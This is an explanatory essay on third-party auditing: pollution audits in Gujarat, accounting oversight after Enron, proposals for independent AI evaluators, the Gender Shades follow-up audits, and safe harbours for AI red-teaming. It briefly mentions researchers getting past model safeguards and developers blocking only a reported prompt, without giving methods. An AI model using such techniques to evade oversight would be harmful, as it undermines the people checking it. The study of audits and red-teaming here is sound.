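Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, gives the reduction as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The fall was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution.

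The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. These plants were the most likely to be punished if an auditor reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was above the limit by a factor of less than one and a half.

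The researchers tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The test lasted only two years, and the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period. About three in ten plants filed no audit report under either system. Better incentives for auditors don't solve this problem, and a similar one arose with New York's employers.

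Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. However, *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), from 3ie, which helped to fund the study, reports that four years later the regulator had still not introduced on-site re-measurement, the part of the scheme that could catch an auditor inventing numbers. Its officials scrutinised the audit reports instead. Duflo and colleagues had argued that the parts depend on one another, since a plant can bribe an auditor it didn't choose if nobody checks the readings. The experiment provides no evidence that the version without re-measurement works as well.

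### What carries over to AI

Among AI audits, bias audits of hiring tools come closest to suiting a system in which a city assigns auditors from a list, sets their fee and repeats some of their audits. There are many employers, the calculation costs little, and a second auditor with the same records should get the same impact ratio. If the city repeated one audit in five, chosen at random, an auditor who falsified ten reports would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one repeated. The New York State Comptroller's review resembled a re-audit and found far more potential violations than the city had.

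The match is worse for the most capable models. Only a handful of companies build them and few organisations can assess them, so a random draw would have few options. An assessor with one client a year would have a 20% chance of a repeat, rather than 89%.

A bigger difference is that pollution can be measured again by an agreed method. Two teams with the same equipment should get similar readings from a chimney, and the law sets a limit on emissions. No such method or limit exists for judging Marlow AI's safeguards, so if a second assessor were harsher than the first, the regulator couldn't tell whether the first had been lenient or had judged the evidence differently. Accuracy bonuses might even do harm, because assessors would earn more by guessing the conventional answer than by reporting an unusual worry.

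A second assessor can still repeat parts of such an audit, such as checking whether Marlow's test logs support the score of 54% and whether the company tested the model it sold. Regulators could start re-audits with these checks while researchers work on methods for the rest.

### Enron and the inspection of auditors

The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other services, so a dispute over the accounts would have put both fees at risk. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost almost all its business.

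Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit body that registers auditors, inspects their work and can fine them. Congress did not change who pays the auditors. It also did not require companies to change auditors regularly, though three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, had testified in favour of this.

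Inspection seems to have improved audits. Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors in countries that let the board inspect them with auditors in countries that refused. Auditors the board could inspect gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. These measures are indirect, since extra warnings aren't necessarily correct. Countries that refuse inspections may also differ from the others in other ways.

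Twenty years of inspection did not make audits reliably good. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits inspected. Inspectors choose many audits because they are riskier, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

Auditors can also undermine inspections by finding out in advance what will be checked. KPMG hired people from the board who brought confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty in a case that also covered cheating in staff exams. The surprise visits in Gujarat would have achieved little if the auditors had known where the colleges would go next.

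Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, draws a different lesson from accountancy. Because an inspector who arrives a year later can examine only what the company kept, Germer thinks oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late unless developers keep records as they work and somebody truly independent verifies them.

### Choosing and paying AI auditors

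Most proposed remedies for the problems with AI audits resemble measures used in Gujarat or in accountancy. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

If a regulator picks the auditor, the company can't look for a lenient one. In its framework for advanced AI, Anthropic (2026) suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators, for example on the rigour of their public reasoning, and randomly assign the best to developers in high-stakes cases. California's ASSURE Act would also have the state assign auditors. OpenAI's blueprint would let developers hire their own, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom campaigns for licensed verification bodies, so it is not a neutral source. The main drawback of assignment is the risk of a poor match, because a random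 draw might send a cyber security specialist to examine biological risks. A regulator that chooses by hand can avoid this but might unfairly favour some auditors.

Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund, which would pay the assessors, so no single client could cut off an assessor's income. Anthropic proposes either this or government money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one body to accredit evaluators, fund them and protect their independence. In Europe, a think tank named interface has called for grants and competitions to develop enough assessors.

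The difficulty is setting the fee. A fixed price suits a bias audit, but an open-ended investigation like METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic is hard to price. If the fee is too low, assessors will skip work, as they did in Gujarat. Contributions would also have to be compulsory, or a company that disliked its last report could stop paying.

Rotation rules limit how long an auditor can keep a client. This stops the two from growing too close, and an auditor who expects a successor to read the file has a reason to be careful. The EU's platform rules set the limit at ten years. Each new auditor has to learn the client's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where that is expensive. Rotation is also weak on its own. Auditors in Gujarat invented readings despite a three-year limit. When the company picks the replacement, it may use the change to look for a more lenient auditor.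 X received no negative conclusions after it replaced the auditor that had criticised it.

### Deciding who can be an auditor

Licensing lets the government exclude incompetent auditors and gives the rest a reason to audit properly, because they could lose their licence. The FRONTIER Act would license assessors, and Anthropic suggests exploring the idea. According to Fathom, Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May 2026 in which independent experts verify whether products meet safety outcomes set by the state.

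Licensing can shut out small newcomers, and it needs officials who can tell good work from bad. Gujarat's auditors could all lose their certificates for lying, but this threat meant little while nobody checked their readings. Fathom generally favours competition between licensed bodies, but accepts that such competition suits voluntary checks better than compulsory ones. If developers choose which body checks them, they may pick the most lenient.

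Doctors and lawyers answer to their professions as well as their clients. An auditor with a recognised professional code could likewise point to it when a client asks for a softer report. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance or know it well. The interviewees agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but did not agree on how much of each they need or who should certify them. Some felt that standards can narrow what auditors examine. The paper recommends separate certification tracks for different specialisms, which makes sense when one auditor works on credit scoring and another on social media.

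Certification alone won't make auditors independent. Groves and colleagues also advise the industry to show how assurance serves clients' business priorities as well as accountability. This advice is realistic where the law doesn't require audits, but it keeps auditors dependent on pleasing their clients.

Professions take a long time to form. Britain's first company auditors, in the 1840s, had no uniform standards or set training. American accountants began to organise only around 1900, and independent audits became an established part of US financial markets in the 1930s, after Congress made them compulsory for public companies.

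### Catching bad audits

In a *re-audit*, somebody independent repeats a random sample of audits, as the colleges did in Gujarat. This is the most direct check on auditors, and it can be fairly cheap where the method is settled. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that their whole package cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and produced benefits of $7,300 per plant. For AI, one drawback is that a second group needs access to confidential material.

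In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini propose a lighter check on auditors, in which companies must disclose the main parts of audit findings so that other experts can review them. They also recommend formal evaluation of auditors, perhaps leading to accreditation. They surveyed 152 people who audit algorithms or do closely related work. Reviewers can spot a bad method in a published report, but they need to see the records to detect invented data.

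*Liability.* Investors can sue a financial auditor who fails to identify false statements in a company's accounts, so auditors have a reason to be careful even when nobody inspects them. But the German Marshall Fund warns that if AI auditors don't know what standard they must meet, fear of lawsuits could make their services useless. An auditor might hedge every sentence or refuse the riskiest clients, whose systems most need attention. Liability would therefore work better for a bias calculation with fixed rules than for a judgement about catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act largely protects its assessors from such lawsuits.

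California's public register will list auditors, while the Cornell researchers who studied New York's law want one that lists audits. A register of audits would be more useful for spotting lenient auditors, because anyone could see if a firm had audited 60 hiring tools and never reported a problem. But employers may withhold audits if the results have to be published, as some in New York did after paying for them. A register could reduce this if companies had to enter each audit when they commissioned it, because missing reports would then be visible. Medical researchers already register trials in this way, before they know the results.

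### How strict can the rules be?

Strict independence rules shrink an already small supply of auditors. In 2022 Rumman Chowdhury, then at Twitter, estimated that only 10 to 20 reputable firms audited algorithms. More firms have entered the market since, but few people can investigate how a leading laboratory trains its models, and many of them learned how by working in one. A rule that excluded anyone who recently worked for a developer would exclude some of the people most likely to know where a bad result might be hidden.

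Rules can also be too loose. Bak-Coleman says that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they assess, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. In an example Bak-Coleman invented, the company being assessed offers the evaluator a job at four times his salary during the evaluation. The example is exaggerated, but developers do recruit from the small group of people who assess them.

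These conflicts need different rules. Making evaluators sell their shares in AI companies costs them money but doesn't exclude any experts. Former employees can disclose their old jobs and stay away from work they took part in. The prospect of a future job needs the strictest rule, because the evaluator can still change the report to please the employer. A rule could bar evaluators from discussing a job with the company during the assessment and from taking one for a year afterwards. Anthropic lists cooling-off periods among its possible safeguards, and Sarbanes-Oxley already imposes a one-year wait in some cases when a company hires a senior finance executive from its audit firm. Such a rule would make evaluation a less attractive career, so evaluators would probably need better pay, which is another argument for pooled funding.

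Governments could also do more of the auditing themselves. Anthropic suggests that a government agency could eventually supplement or even replace private evaluators. Developers wouldn't pay the agency's staff, and if the staff had a legal right of access, they wouldn't need developers' goodwill. But they would face the same job offers as private evaluators, and a minister who wanted to attract AI companies might prefer a lenient report.

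## Do audits change what companies do?

After a bad audit, a company may fix the fault, change how it builds and tests its other products, or face fines, lawsuits or lost customers. One of these can happen without the others. For example, the vendor of the CV-sifting system could correct the scores it gives to women but never check how the system treats disabled applicants.

There is fairly good evidence that companies fix faults once an outsider has publicly named them, but less evidence that they look for similar faults elsewhere. Legal consequences depend mostly on whether a regulator or court takes up the findings.

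### Gender Shades

The clearest case concerns software that guesses from a photo whether someone is male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one common set of test photos and 86% of another, so a product could do well on these sets and still fail often on darker-skinned people. The researchers built a more balanced set from photos of members of parliament and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

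Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates across the groups tested.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
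| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of receiving the results. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall error rates fell too, so the companies did not have to give up accuracy for other groups.

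The follow-up study was not an experiment, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to the audit. Nobody had tested Amazon's or Kairos's software in 2017, so it may also have been improving, from a worse start. The researchers chose Amazon because it was promoting its software to the police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, so the two were not a random sample. Buolamwini also worked on both studies and had an interest in finding that the first had succeeded.

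Still, the audit probably had some effect. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their new versions. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, had overall error rates of 8.7% and 6.6% in 2018, within the range of the named companies' rates before the audit (6.2% to 12.1%). That would be expected if unnamed companies had felt less pressure to improve.

IBM's response also shows why somebody independent should repeat the test after a fix. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, counting only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. The follow-up audit found an error rate of 17.0% for the same group.

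### The faults nobody had named

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on 1,600 photos of celebrities in October 2019. Public audits had already named Microsoft and Amazon for their errors in guessing gender, but none had covered Clarifai. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups on that task was 0.25 points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai.

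Amazon's gap was 31.4 points before Raji and Buolamwini publicly named the company. The two tests used different photos, and celebrities may be easier to classify, but a change this large makes it more plausible that naming companies publicly leads them to improve.

The same software also estimated people's ages, which the earlier audits had not tested. The gap in accuracy on this task was about 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon. The researchers suggest that companies may fix only the tasks on which outsiders have embarrassed them. That is plausible, but guessing someone's age is also harder than guessing their gender. Even Microsoft, the most accurate of the three, was within eight years only 74% of the time. Clarifai, which had not been audited, had a smaller gap of 11 points.

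Some companies made changes that went beyond a single product. Microsoft set up an internal committee on AI ethics in the months after the Gender Shades audit, and IBM published a set of principles, though neither step necessarily changed much. In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to the police until there was a federal law on it. Campaigners and a US senator had cited the audit in letters about the technology, but the June 2020 decisions came during mass protests over racial equality, which probably mattered more.

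Auditing a company's general practice directly may help to change it. Raji and colleagues cite research on tax in Australia and Malaysia, where auditors examined companies' procedures for complying with the law as well as the documents they submitted. The companies later paid more of the tax they owed. Similarly, an auditor could check how the CV-sifting vendor tests each new version.

### Which audits have consequences?

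The broadest review is by Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, who called audits a "broken bus" on the road to accountability. The researchers went through computing conference papers from 2018 to 2022, reading some proceedings in full and searching two large digital libraries for words such as "audit", "bias" and "fairness". They found 341 relevant papers and sorted them into four groups:

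- audits of products, models or algorithms
- audits of datasets
- audits of the wider setting in which people use a system, such as a child welfare service
- papers about auditing itself

They also looked at examples from journalism, campaign groups, government, law firms and consultancies. They counted many kinds of results as impact, including press coverage, and still concluded that "only a subset" of audits led to the accountability auditors wanted.

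The review doesn't give the percentage of audits that changed what a company did, and it can't be calculated from the 341 papers reviewed. Some of the papers are about auditing itself, so there was no company to change. For many of the others, the impact was unclear, partly because it can take years to appear. Many academic auditors also may not have been trying to change a particular company. Only 14% of the abstracts of product audits mentioned accountability.

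The researchers judged that journalists had the most impact. After an investigation by the news organisation The Markup, for example, the US abolished a liver transplant algorithm that had favoured rich, urban patients. Lawyers and campaigners also had successes. The British group Foxglove helped stop the Home Office from using an algorithm to sort visa applications, and the ACLU won a court order against cuts that an algorithm had made to disabled people's benefits in Idaho.

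However, the comparison is biased towards journalists. The researchers collected academic papers systematically but chose prominent organisations and cases from outside academia, so they were less likely to find non-academic investigations that changed nothing.

Audits seem to achieve more when they name a company, say what it should do and reach someone with power over the company. HireVue, the hiring software company accused of overstating its civil rights audit, stopped analysing applicants' faces only after campaigners had complained to the Federal Trade Commission. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) gives the £12.7 million fine that the UK's ICO imposed on TikTok as an example of an audit with serious consequences. But the ICO can investigate and fine companies, and this fine was for misusing children's data, so it is little evidence of what happens when an auditor without those powers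 finds a biased algorithm.

Organisations sometimes act without being fined. Verma and colleagues report that Twitter stopped using an image-cropping algorithm for most previews after it acknowledged a bias problem. Companies rarely publish their internal audits, so many fixes and ignored warnings never become public.

For the newest models, the evidence is mainly individual cases. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside assessors had found safety and security problems that developers then fixed, but they did not compare these with the problems developers left alone. A study like *Actionable Auditing* would need a dated list of flaws reported by outsiders, and tests of later versions. The tests would also need newly worded prompts, because a developer can block the reported prompt without removing the underlying weakness.

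### Auditing without permission

Much of the evidence so far comes from people who did not ask for the company's consent. The Gender Shades researchers used the products as any paying software developer would. Journalists also collect data from websites, request public records and ask readers to share what appears on their screens. If a company publishes a model for download, researchers can test it on their own computers, without needing an account that the company could close.

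Independent researchers need an account to test most leading models, and the company can close it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited many common safety tests, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work. A suspension can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees and interrupt their other projects.

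Auditors also face legal risks. US law lets a company sue people who access a computer without authorisation or get round technical protections for copyrighted work. Lawyers disagree about how these laws apply to someone who only types an unusual request into a model. In a copyright case, OpenAI has argued that the New York Times's research into its model amounted to hacking.

Nobody knows how much research these risks have prevented. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal discussions among themselves and other researchers, some of whom reported delaying work or choosing less sensitive subjects. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the discussions did not include people who had given up on such research.

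The rules were still unclear in November 2025, when Davidson, Burnat and colleagues compared the terms of five AI companies (*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, 2026). OpenAI's terms, for example, forbade using its services to predict, based solely on profiling or personal traits, whether someone will commit a crime. This rule is sensible for police forces, but read literally, it would also stop a researcher from testing whether ChatGPT makes racially biased predictions of that kind.

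Companies can also enforce clear rules badly. In October 2026 OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher who had used its tools to study the software in his own television. It restored the account 11 days later and apologised, according to *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. An OpenAI engineer called such blocks "mostly accidental", according to VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026). The researcher was not auditing OpenAI, but an auditor who attacks a model's safeguards would look more suspicious than he did.

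### Safe harbours and flaw reports

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to make two such promises. Under a *legal safe harbour*, companies would not sue researchers acting in good faith. Under a *technical safe harbour*, they would make reasonable efforts not to penalise these researchers' accounts, and would restore any they had wrongly suspended.

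In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would stop testing if they came across other people's private data. The company could not be the only judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time.

OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic safety research after reading an early draft of the paper. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for such protection, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written for the state's governor, also argued for it.

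A company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal law, and generating some kinds of images is illegal even as a test. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but a test for racial bias may not count as security research. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued that the law should explicitly protect tests for bias, discrimination and harmful outputs.

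*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that contracts with assessors who work inside a company include a safe harbour, limited to agreed methods within the agreed scope. This could help METR or Apollo Research, but not a journalist without a contract.

Researchers also need somewhere to report what they find. Software security has established rules about whom to tell and when. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that AI had no equivalent. When hundreds of other companies have built a flawed model into their products, it isn't clear who should hear about the flaw first.

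Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face proposed adapting the rules for disclosing software flaws into a system of "coordinated flaw disclosure" for AI. It would include a way to settle disputes, which matters more for AI than for ordinary software because a company may deny that a biased answer is a flaw. The Gender Shades researchers followed a similar procedure, sending the companies their results about seven weeks before the press named them. Eventually publishing the reports and responses would show how often developers act on outside findings.

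### Misuse and privacy

Companies have good reasons for some of their restrictions on testing. If someone asks a model for help with a dangerous virus, the company often can't tell whether that person is testing the safeguards or planning an attack. Publishing a successful attack before the company has fixed the weakness can help criminals. Tests can also harm bystanders' privacy, since researchers have got models to reveal personal information from their training data.

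Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, not on what they called themselves, so an attacker would gain nothing by posing as a researcher. This works well for lawsuits, because a court can examine the evidence afterwards, but less well for suspensions, because the company has to act while the person is still using the model. Wrong guesses have also become more harmful since 2024, because some models can now break into well-defended computer systems.

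The group proposes letting universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. This would relieve companies of some difficult decisions, but it could exclude journalists and people without the right connections. Vetting is also hard. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told the workshop that there was no clear way to know which evaluators to trust on which subjects.

Many useful audits don't help attackers or expose anyone's data. For example, a researcher might give a chatbot the same invented CV under different names. Companies could protect that kind of test now and reserve advance vetting for research on weapons and hacking.
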